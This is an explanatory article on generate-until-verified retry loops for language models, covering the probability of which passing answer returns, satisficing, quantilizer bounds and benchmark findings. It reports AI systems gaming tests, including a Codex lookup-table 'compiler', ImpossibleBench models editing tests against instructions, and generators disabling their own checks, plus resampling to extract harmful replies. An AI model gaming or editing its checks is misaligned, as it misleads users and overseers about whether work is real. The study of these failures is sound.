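# Generate-until-verified retry loops in language-model systems: which passing answer comes back, and when to trust it

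## What is a generate-until-verified loop, and in what sense does it satisfice?

A generate-until-verified loop is a program that asks a language model for an answer, checks it automatically, and asks again if it fails. Programmers use these loops because models sometimes write incorrect programs or proofs. The check is most often a set of tests, and the loop runs until an attempt passes or the money runs out. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer such a loop as a single command in their coding tools, and a run can continue for hours unattended.

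In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon developed an account of human choice in which a person takes the first option that meets a set standard, and he named this satisficing. His account helps explain what sort of answer these loops return and how far to trust it.

### The loop and its parts

In its plainest form the loop fits in five lines:

```
for attempt in 1 to N:
    answer = generator(task)
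    if verifier(answer) accepts:
        return answer
return "nothing passed"
```

The generator is the language model together with its prompt and any tools it can use, such as a file editor or a terminal. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an attempt, such as tests, a proof checker, a fixed rule, or sometimes another model. N is the retry budget, the maximum number of attempts per task. The stopping rule in the fourth line, called the first-pass rule, returns the first attempt the verifier accepts without checking whether a later one would be better.

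In practice, budgets often limit tokens, turns or hours instead of attempts, and authors who do count attempts disagree about whether to include the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Bounded Loops* that a budget of *b* retries equals a budget of *b* + 1 attempts. N counts every attempt, including the first.

As written, the loop performs blind retries. The generator receives only the task each time, with no record of earlier failures, so its attempts are independent. Changing the second line to `generator(task, earlier failures)` makes the retries informed, so the model can use its previous code, the error messages, or a reviewer's complaint to write the next attempt. Most commercial tools do this. Informed retries work better on many tasks but are harder to reason about, because the attempts are no longer independent.

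### How a model produces an attempt

Blind retries would achieve nothing if the model gave the same answer every time. It usually doesn't, because it writes by drawing lots. A model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or symbols. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. The conversion from scores *s* to probabilities *p* is

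p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j* and *T* is the temperature, a number that the user or the tool's maker sets.

Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 87 percent and the lowest token's falls below 2 percent. At 2, the probabilities are 51, 31 and 19 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top token every time, so a blind retry repeats the failed attempt almost word for word on all N tries. A high temperature makes the attempts more varied, but much of the added variety is nonsense.

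The prior is the probability that the generator gives each possible attempt before the verifier checks it. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular text is very unlikely. For example, a text of 500 tokens at 99 percent each has less than a 1 percent chance. But thousands of texts amount to the same program with different variable names or comments, and their probabilities add up. For most purposes, it makes sense to think of the prior as spread over kinds of answer, with some probability on the standard solution, some on the standard solution with a common bug, and a little on something clever.

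### Tests, and the two ways they go wrong

The usual verifier for code is a suite of unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a median function might check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2. The suite accepts the code if every test passes.

That single test would also accept a function that returns the last number in the list, which is a false acceptance. A second test, in which 5, 9, 1 must give 5, rejects that function. But both tests still accept a function that sorts the list and takes the middle element without averaging the middle pair when the length is even. That function is wrong for 1, 2, 3, 4, and neither test uses an even-length list. False rejection is the opposite error. A test that requires an adding function to return exactly 0.3 for 0.1 plus 0.2 will fail correct code, since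 ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004.

Two rates describe a verifier's reliability. The true-accept rate, β, is the chance that it accepts a correct attempt, so the false-rejection rate is 1 − β. The false-accept rate, α, is the chance that it accepts an incorrect attempt. A false rejection wastes an attempt and, when retries are informed, may lead the model to break correct code to pass a bad test. A false acceptance ends the loop with a false pass, meaning that the user receives a wrong answer marked as a success.

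The false-accept rate α depends on which mistakes a test suite has to catch, so it is not a fixed property of the suite. In *Bounded Loops*, the researchers deliberately broke the files that their own checks were supposed to inspect, then repaired the checks that let broken files through. The repaired checks made no false acceptances in 209 trials, which puts α at 1.8 percent or less. When the researchers froze the checks and broke the files in new ways, α rose to 23.3 percent. In a retry loop, the generator produces the mistakes, so α depends on the generator as well as the tests.

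Some checks pass even when the thing they inspect is missing. The same researchers found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of loops, all of which had shipped and passed review. A generator can pass a check like this in one attempt by deleting the file.

### Simon's rule

Economists of Simon's day modelled a chooser who knows every option, works out what each would bring, and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in 1955, Simon proposed instead a chooser whose model of the situation is simple enough to compute. This chooser sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the dividing line is called the aspiration level. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller compares each offer with that price and accepts the first one that reaches it. *Satisficing Behavior*, an encyclopedia entry,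 applies the same idea to games, where a player need only look for a good move, not the best one.

Offers for houses tend to arrive one at a time, so a seller who turns down $16,000 may never see $25,000. If both offers came at once, the seller would take $25,000, even though both are acceptable.

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, applied the satisficing rule to a simple creature that wanders in search of food, sees only a little way ahead, and heads for the first heap it spots. How well this works depends heavily on how densely food is distributed. Similarly, how well a retry loop works depends heavily on how likely its generator is to produce a correct answer.

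| Simon's chooser | The loop |
|---|---|
| Options | Attempts |
| Order in which options turn up | Random draws from the prior, so likelier attempts tend to come earlier |
| Aspiration level | The verifier's pass mark |
| Satisfactory or unsatisfactory | Accept or reject |
| Stop at the first satisfactory option | First-pass rule |
| Limited time and patience | Retry budget N |

The loop closely resembles the house seller's problem, but three differences matter. The seller's threshold applies directly to what the seller wants, since an offer of $16,000 is worth $16,000, whereas a passing test is only evidence about the code. In Simon's account, aspirations also rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A verifier's pass mark normally stays fixed for the whole run, unless the generator can edit the tests and so lower the pass mark. Preventing this is central to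 Bhardwaj and colleagues' definition of a "bounded loop", which consists of a worker, a declared budget, and a gate that the worker cannot write to. Finally, a house seller does not create the buyers, but the generator produces every option the verifier checks.

The loop differs from a maximiser, which would compare all the options using a score fine enough to separate them. The practical version of a maximiser is Best-of-N, which generates N attempts and returns the one with the highest score. If a test suite only reports pass or fail, a maximiser can't choose among the passing answers because they all tie. The loop also differs from a lottery that gives every acceptable answer the same chance. It favours answers the model writes often, so it nearly always returns a textbook sorting program rather than a bizarre but correct one. It also favours a wrong answer that happens to pass, if the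 model writes that answer often.

### Loops in use, and who says "done"

An ordinary coding agent (a language model that works in repeated steps with tools) has no verifier of its own. As OpenAI describes it, the model keeps calling tools until it writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. The model may run tests along the way, but it doesn't have to. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of this unstructured agent loop. The procedures below all add something to the loop, and they differ mostly in who or what decides that the work is finished.

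The Ralph loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, feeds an agent the same prompt in an infinite loop, according to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026). Each time, the agent picks a task from a written specification and implements it, and then the loop restarts with the model's memory wiped. Wiping the memory prevents the decline in quality that comes with a long, cluttered context, but it uses a lot of tokens. According to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, software engineer Geoffrey Huntley showed the technique at a San Francisco meetup in June 2025 and published the basic script that July.

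Although the agent's memory is wiped between rounds, each retry is informed by earlier ones because the code persists. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a version that also keeps the history of changes, a progress log, a task list and a file of lessons that the agent writes for later rounds. In DreamHost's stricter account, the next round receives the raw failure output, with no curation by the model.

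In Osmani's version, a single task is done when the tests and type checks pass, and the loop then commits the code. The whole run ends when his sample script finds an agreed completion phrase in the agent's output. If the phrase never appears, an iteration limit stops the loop.

OpenAI added the `/goal` command to Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, in version 0.128.0. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, dates the release to 30 April 2026, and gihyo.jp (2026) reported that the command became generally available on 21 May. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop and noted that it works mainly through two stored prompts, which the tool inserts at the end of a turn.

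The user types an objective and an end state that Codex can verify, such as a migrated codebase compiling in strict mode. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text as both its starting prompt and the criteria for deciding whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. It also stops when it exhausts its token budget. So the model that did the work also judges whether it is finished, using test results as evidence if there are any.

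Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command of the same name, but it uses a separate small model to decide whether the condition is met. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn this model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. A "not yet met" verdict comes with a reason, which guides the next turn. This is an improvement on letting the working model judge itself, but the small model cannot run commands or open files. It has access only to what the working model has put into the conversation, so it could well accept a clean pass from the wrong tests. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns against mistaking this evaluator for a reviewer, since it checks whether the stated rules hold, not whether the work is good. Users who want a stricter check can install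 a script, which Claude Code runs whenever the model tries to stop.

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026, an AI agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent edits one file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, keeps the edit only if the score improves, and repeats. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the trained model predicts text held back from training; lower is better. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a two-day run of 700 experiments that yielded 20 improvements. Applied to a larger model, the same 20 changes sped up training by 11 percent.

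Each accepted edit becomes the standard that the next one must beat, so the loop satisfices with an aspiration level that only rises. The test for each edit is an objective score from an evaluation file that the agent is told not to change. But that rule is written in plain English in an instruction file, and the project's standard setup has users turn off the agent's permission checks. The run as a whole has no completion condition. Kahn repeats an analyst's description of the instructions as including a stopping criterion, but the text that Verdent, a software vendor, quotes from the file tells the agent to continue until a human stops it.

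*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, compares the Ralph and autoresearch patterns as ways of searching. Both refine one codebase through a single chain of versions, but Ralph returns the last version and autoresearch returns the one that scored best on the tests visible to the agent. When a late change breaks something, the two return different programs.

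**Theorem proving.** A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The generator writes a candidate proof of a formally stated theorem, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. If the check fails, the error message can go into the next attempt. The proof counts as done when the kernel accepts it, and no model judges the result. The kernel checks the whole proof, so it cannot accept a wrong one by missing cases, as unit tests can. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

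## Which passing answer does the loop return?

When a loop of blind retries returns an answer, the probability of each answer depends only on the prior and the verifier. For example, suppose a player rolls two dice until the total is 11 or 12. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, two give 11 and one gives 12. The other rolls only delay the result, so the player ends on 11 two times in three. If the player may roll only five times, the game usually ends with neither total, but when one does turn up, it is still 11 two times in three.

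### The prior with the failures struck out

Write p(y) for the prior probability of an attempt y. The pass probability Z is the sum of p(y) over every attempt that the verifier accepts. For the loop to return a passing answer y on attempt k, the first k − 1 attempts must fail and attempt k must be y. The chance of that is

(1 − Z)^(k − 1) · p(y).

Summing over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the chance q(y) that a loop with no cap returns y:

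q(y) = p(y) / Z if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

The loop removes failing answers from the prior and multiplies the probability p(y) of each remaining answer y by 1/Z, where Z is the probability that a single attempt passes. This is rejection sampling. If the verifier accepts y only some of the time, p(y) is also multiplied by that acceptance probability, and Z is recalculated to include it.

With a budget of N attempts, the loop returns y with probability p(y) · (1 − (1 − Z)^N) / Z and returns some answer with probability 1 − (1 − Z)^N. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that a returned answer is y, which is still p(y)/Z. A larger budget therefore makes the loop more likely to return an answer but doesn't change how likely a returned answer is to be y. Without a cap, the mean number of attempts is 1/Z. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a mean of (1 − (1 − Z)^N) / Z for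 a loop capped at N attempts.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the same law for correctness. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and b the chance that it is both wrong and accepted. The first accepted attempt is then wrong with probability b/(a + b), and the loop takes 1/(a + b) attempts on average. The proof assumes that attempts are independent, but the checks within an attempt can depend on each other in any way. If five tests all miss the same errors, b is higher but the formula still holds.

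The same proof shows that the number of rejections is independent of whether the accepted answer is correct. For one task with fixed probabilities, a pass on attempt 400 is therefore as likely to be correct as a pass on attempt 1. But users rarely know those probabilities, so many rejections are evidence that the task is hard and a reason to trust the answer less.

When Z is small, 1/Z attempts is a long wait, and a cleverer procedure can't always shorten it. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) construct a task over strings of D binary digits in which a query to the generator gives useful information only if it exactly matches a hidden string. They prove that any algorithm needs at least 2^(D − 1) queries on average, which is about a million for 21 digits. The result applies when there is no process verifier, a checker that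 can judge an unfinished answer and so stop a doomed attempt early. Most test suites can't serve as process verifiers because they need a complete program.

### Genuine, accidental and gaming answers

Accepted answers fall into three kinds. Genuine answers do what the task requires. Accidental false passes are honest attempts with a bug that the tests miss. Gaming answers pass by exploiting the tests, for example by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

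The loop scales the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the odds that one kind comes first rather than another equal the ratio of their prior probabilities. Three tasks with invented numbers illustrate this.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Very hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, per attempt | 20% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Accidental false pass, per attempt | 2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
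| Gaming, per attempt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pass probability Z | 22.1% | 0.3% | 0.151% |
| Mean wait with no cap | 4.5 attempts | 333 attempts | 662 attempts |
| Genuine share of returned answers | 90% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Gaming share of returned answers | 0.5% | 33% | 66% |
| Chance of returning anything, N = 10 | 92% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Chance of returning anything, N = 1,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 78% |

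The model games the tests at the same rate on all three tasks, once in a thousand attempts. On the easy task, a genuine answer nearly always arrives first, and a user might run the loop a hundred times without seeing a gaming answer. On the very hard task, genuine answers are so rare that gaming answers make up two thirds of those the loop returns. How often real models game their tests has to be measured, but a low rate per attempt does not guarantee a low rate among returned answers.

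The odds between any two kinds of passing answer do not depend on the third. Suppose better tests for the very hard task catch every accidental false pass but no gaming. The odds of a gamed answer against a genuine one stay at 100 to 1, and gamed answers rise from 66 to 99 percent of those returned. The better tests still help, because the loop returns wrong answers less often for a given budget, but they don't help a user who has an accepted answer and wants to know if it's genuine.

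Aksu writes the odds rule in terms of the verifier's true-accept rate β and false-accept rate α. If a single attempt is correct with odds o, an accepted one is correct with odds o · β/α. On the easy task, assuming that the tests accept every correct answer, β is 1 and the odds before checking are 1 to 4. Wrong answers make up 80 percent of all attempts, and wrong answers that pass the tests make up 2.1 percent, so α is about 2.6 percent and the odds improve 38-fold, to 9.5 to 1.

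The hard task's test suite seems far stricter, with an α of only 0.2 percent, and passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 500. Those odds were 1 to 999 before checking, so they rise only to about 1 to 2. For the hard task to match the easy one, α would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. How low the false-accept rate needs to be depends on the chance that an attempt is correct.

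### Raising the budget

Suppose a thousand tasks are all as hard as the middle one in the table. With a budget of 10 attempts per task, the loop returns about 30 answers, of which 10 are genuine, 10 are accidental false passes and 10 come from gaming the verifier. The other 970 tasks end with "nothing passed". With a budget of 1,000, the loop returns about 950 answers, roughly 317 of each kind. The larger budget adds about 307 genuine answers and 614 false passes, and about 920 fewer tasks end with "nothing passed".

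On a thousand very hard tasks, the trade is much worse. The small budget returns 15 answers, almost certainly none of them genuine, and the large one returns about 780, of which 5 are genuine. When the loop reports a failure, the user knows the task still needs doing, but a false pass hides this. So whether the larger budget is an improvement depends on how much harm a false pass does.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies the use of passing answers as training data, reaches the same conclusions. The chance that a passing answer is false depends on the model's ability and the verifier's defects, not directly on N. But the paper calls a large N a "probability amplifier" because it lets answers that pass very rarely reach the training set.

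*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the limiting formula predicts real loops, using 12 language models as both generators and verifiers in all 144 pairings. For each problem, the generator made up to ten attempts until the verifier labelled one correct. The predicted gain in accuracy for each pair was precision minus the generator's accuracy on a single attempt. The correlation between predicted and measured gain, averaged over nine sets of problems, was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as the theory implies, because the formula assumes that every loop eventually finds something to accept.

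When no attempt passed, Zhao and colleagues' loop returned the last one. Its final answer could be wrong either because the verifier accepted a wrong attempt or because it rejected them all and the last one was wrong. On the hard task with ten attempts, 97 percent of the time the loop would return an answer that had just failed its tests. A loop that reports "nothing passed" avoids returning a failed answer.

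Retries can make up for a weak model only up to a point. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that no number of retries lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model is more likely to be right in one attempt than the weak model is when its answer passes. On the hard task above, retries can't raise accuracy above one third, so a stronger model that is right 40 percent of the time does better with one attempt and no tests. The weak model can still do better if its user has a better verifier, and a proof checker that accepts no wrong proofs removes the limit entirely.

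### A bound on rare bad answers

Some answers are bad in ways that nobody has listed in advance, such as a program that passes the tests and also deletes the user's files. Let e be the total prior probability of such a class of bad answers. At most, all of the class passes the tests. The chance that a returned answer belongs to it is therefore at most

e / Z.

If e is one in a million and 1 percent of attempts at a task pass, a returned answer is bad at most 1 time in 10,000. On a task where 0.001 percent of attempts pass, the limit is 1 time in 10. The limit is a thousand times higher for the same model and the same e because passing is rarer.

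The loop reaches this limit only if every bad answer passes. If bad answers pass at the same rate as attempts in general, the chance of returning one is e, the same as for a single unchecked attempt. Gaming answers always pass, because an answer counts as gaming only if it passes, so in the three tasks the gaming share equals e/Z exactly.

Capping the number of attempts gives some extra protection. Across all runs, including those that return nothing, the chance of returning a bad answer is at most e times the mean number of attempts, which never exceeds the smaller of N and 1/Z. On the 0.001 percent task with a budget of 1,000 attempts, at most about 1 run in 1,000 returns a bad answer. But only 1 run in 100 returns any answer, so the limit among returned answers is still 1 in 10.

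Using the bound requires knowing e, and a test of a few attempts will usually report zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. The study put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. At a temperature of zero, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1, it complied at least once on 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These were chat replies, not programs, so the numbers do not carry over to coding loops, but they show that a model's rare answers can go unseen for thousands of attempts.

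The same researchers offer a way to measure e with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it often produces harmful replies, sample from this altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, only about 5 percent of 500-sample batches from the original model would contain a harmful reply.

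### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper, proves a bound of the same form for a hypothetical agent called a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was then a researcher, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015) and described the proposal as a way to make satisficing precise. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the base distribution. Its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of acting on the base distribution directly, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody can say in advance which actions are costly.

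If utility is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a loop with no cap on retries is a quantilizer whose base distribution is the prior and whose q is Z. The quantilizer's factor of 1/q is then 1/Z, which gives e/Z when every bad answer costs 1 and every other answer costs 0.

The essay *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's result in terms of the largest factor by which an agent raises any action's probability above its base probability. For a given limit on that factor, quantilizing earns the most utility. For the loop, a short argument shows the converse, that the first-pass rule has the smallest such factor of any rule that always returns a passing answer. Any such rule must spread a total probability of 1 over answers whose prior probabilities add up to Z, so it must multiply at least one answer's probability by 1/Z or more, and the first-pass rule multiplies each of them by exactly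 1/Z.

A designer chooses a quantilizer's q and keeps it fixed, whereas the task's pass rate sets the loop's q. On the task where 0.001 percent of attempts pass, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would return a passing answer only 1 time in 1,000, and its cost factor would stay at 100. The loop returns only passing answers, so its factor rises to 100,000, although nobody chose that value. A retry budget partly restores the designer's control. If runs that return nothing count as harmless, a budget of N attempts keeps the factor at or below N, so a budget of 100 gives the same guarantee as q = 1 percent.

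The bound is uninformative when Z is at most e, because e/Z is then at least 1. This happens when a person keeps asking a model for something harmful until it complies. The person acts as the verifier and accepts only harmful replies, so Z equals e and the returned reply is always harmful.

The limit on how much a loop can raise the probability of a bad answer weakens across many runs. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and loops have a similar problem. Suppose a project uses several loops, each with Z = 10 percent, and a particular combination of their answers is dangerous. Two loops can raise the probability of that combination by a factor of 100, and six loops by a factor of a million.

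Both bounds are relative to a starting distribution. MIRI warns that the quantilizer's safety depends strongly on how its designers specify that distribution. In a retry loop, the starting distribution is whatever the model already has, so if the model games tests in 5 percent of its attempts, e is 5 percent before the loop multiplies it.

### When the formula stops holding

The derivation assumes independent attempts, a fixed prompt, and a verifier that the generator cannot alter. Each assumption can fail in ordinary use.

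**Shared plans.** Attempts are not independent if an agent writes one plan at the start of a run and follows it in every retry. Suppose that 10 percent of runs start with a good plan, under which each attempt is genuine 1 percent of the time and never games the tests. The other 90 percent start with a bad plan, under which no attempt is genuine and 0.1 percent game the tests. Across all runs, an attempt is genuine 0.1 percent of the time and games the tests 0.09 percent of the time, so the formula predicts that 47 percent of returned answers game the tests. The true share depends on the budget. It is 48 percent with a budget of 10 and 85 percent with a budget of 1,000, because nearly all runs with good plans finish early and the later attempts go to runs with bad plans. The formula still holds within each run, given its plan. At a temperature of zero, every attempt in a run is the same, so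 the loop returns its first attempt or nothing.

Each prompt has its own values of e and Z. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If rewording raises e from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 while Z stays at 1 percent, the limit on bad answers rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

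Informed retries change the prompt at every step, so no single prior describes the whole run. A weaker bound still holds if, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt is bad with probability at most e and passes with probability at least Z. The mean number of attempts is then at most 1/Z, so the chance of returning a bad answer is at most e/Z. Zhao and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the cost of a different retry scheme without assuming independence. However, e now has to cover every history the loop can produce, including those in which the model has failed fifty times and has read every test.

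If the generator can change the tests, a failed attempt can still affect the next one. Suppose that on the hard task, where Z is 0.3 percent, another 0.3 percent of attempts fail but leave the tests disabled. By the odds rule, half of all runs would disable the tests before any attempt passes them. In those runs, the next attempt passes whatever it contains, and on this task it is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. About five sixths of returned answers would then be wrong, up from two thirds. A bounded loop prevents this because the generator cannot write to its gate.

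## What do wrong answers that pass look like, and how common are they?

Automated program repair tools, which try to fix bugs without a programmer, ran generate-until-verified loops years before language models could write useful code. Researchers who checked the patches that had passed found that most were wrong.

### The program-repair precedent

A repair tool of this kind starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It changes the code, runs the tests, and repeats until every test passes. GenProg, a prominent example, copies and deletes code within the program and recombines the more promising changes. RSRepair makes random changes, and AE works through candidates in a fixed order. Their developers reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs, RSRepair 24 of 24, and AE 54 of 105.

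In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches. Many had passed without producing the right output on the tests, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. They corrected the scripts and then checked whether each passing patch fixed its bug.

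| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Precision counted by bug was between 11 and 20 percent. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early. If a feature crashes and no other test uses it, removing the feature makes every test pass. Some of the patches also created security vulnerabilities. The researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three tools.

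They also added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and reran it, and it produced no patches. The new tests rejected the wrong patches, and GenProg could rarely write a correct one.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the patches available to two better tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs. No version of the tools could produce a correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and no bug had more than four correct patches. Passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. The ratio was only tens to one for PHP, whose test suite had about ten times as many tests as any other program's in the study.

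A tool that tried patches in random order would almost always find a wrong passing patch before a correct one. SPR ranks its candidates by handwritten rules, and Prophet ranks them by their resemblance to successful human patches. In their standard configurations, both could produce a correct patch for 19 of the bugs. The first patch to pass was correct for 11 of them with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. Both tools used the same tests, so the difference came from the order in which they tried patches. In a retry loop, the model's prior determines that order.

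When the tools could try more kinds of change, the patches they could generate included correct ones for more bugs. But they often found correct patches for fewer bugs, because testing took longer and more wrong patches passed before the tools reached the correct one.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how wrong passing patches were. The researchers collected 998 buggy student programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one for the repair tool to work from and one kept for checking its patches. They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) 20 times per problem with fresh random seeds. The median passing patch passed 75 percent of the tests kept for checking. When a program already passed most of its tests, repairing it was more likely to break something than to fix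 it.

Some of the students' own fixes were false passes too, and the tools did no worse than the students. A person who edits until the tests pass is also running a generate-until-verified loop.

The ratios from 2015 and 2016 come from tools that edited code with little or no model of what programmers write. A language model favors code that resembles human work, as Prophet's ranking did, so its passing answers are correct far more often. Its wrong answers that pass also look different, since few of them delete a feature.

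### Near misses

Stroebl and colleagues examined ten model-written programs that had passed the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, but failed a larger set of tests. Logic errors were common. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, converted every number to an integer first. The error didn't show up in the standard tests, which contained only integers. Another program crashed on an empty list, and a third gave correct results but was too slow on large inputs. Ten programs are too few to estimate how common each kind of mistake is.

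Some failures came from unclear exercises. On one task, several programs raised an error when given an empty list, while the larger test set expected an empty list back. The task description didn't specify which to do, so it is debatable whether those programs were wrong.

Weaker models produced these near misses more often, mostly on tasks with poor standard tests. Programs that passed only the standard tests were also less likely than those that passed every test to follow style instructions, such as using a naming convention or commenting each line. Failing to follow such instructions may therefore be weak evidence of a hidden bug in a passing answer, although nobody has tested it as a warning sign in a working retry loop.

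### Features that work alone

Short exercises leave little room for parts of a program to interfere with each other. *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, tests coding agents on larger programs. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a piece of system software from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. Each task has two test suites. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them any number of times. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements, and the reference solution passes both suites.

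The score that matters is the held-out gap, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Strong and weak models all scored near the maximum on the visible tests but differed widely on the hidden ones, so a user who saw only the visible results could not have told them apart. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points, whichever search procedure controlled it.

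The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, while some runs on tasks over 25,000 lines reached 100 points. The trend is loose (R² = 0.21), and some short programs had awkward interactions while some long ones divided easily into parts.

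Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of connections between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Sparse testing may also contribute. The longest tasks have about nine times as much code as the shortest, but both groups average just over 50 visible tests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of program size from the effect of having fewer tests per line of code.

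The researchers read a sample of the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs that missed edge cases, programs whose features worked only in isolation, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, and features that failed in combination were the most common problem. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had created. That database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

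In the most striking exploit, Codex, working on the C compiler task, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking. The term fits the lookup table but fits the database poorly, because a sincere but failed attempt to build a coherent database would leave the same gap. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the cause.

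A program can also pass a demanding test suite and still miss a whole category of requirement. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had already passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it scored 97.8 percent on the visible tests and 83.3 percent on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the loss came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so rerunning it in a loop could not have revealed this fault.

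### Answers that game the tests

On an ordinary task, it can be hard to tell an honest mistake from gaming the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering the tests to contradict the specification, so a solution that follows the specification cannot pass. It uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model must fix reported bugs in real open-source projects.

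The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so if the specification implies that a function should return 4, the altered test requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5. The model was instructed to put the specification first, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one, so any pass counted as cheating.

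GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and on 2.9 percent (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of the difference may come from the setup. On SWE-bench the model had tools and a whole codebase to work in, whereas on LiveCodeBench it could only submit code and read the test results. In these experiments, giving models more tools generally led to more cheating. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, rates were similar across developers, at 54 percent for GPT-5, 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Runs could include several submissions with feedback, which raised the rates somewhat.

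The passing answers used four methods:

- editing the tests, despite the instruction not to
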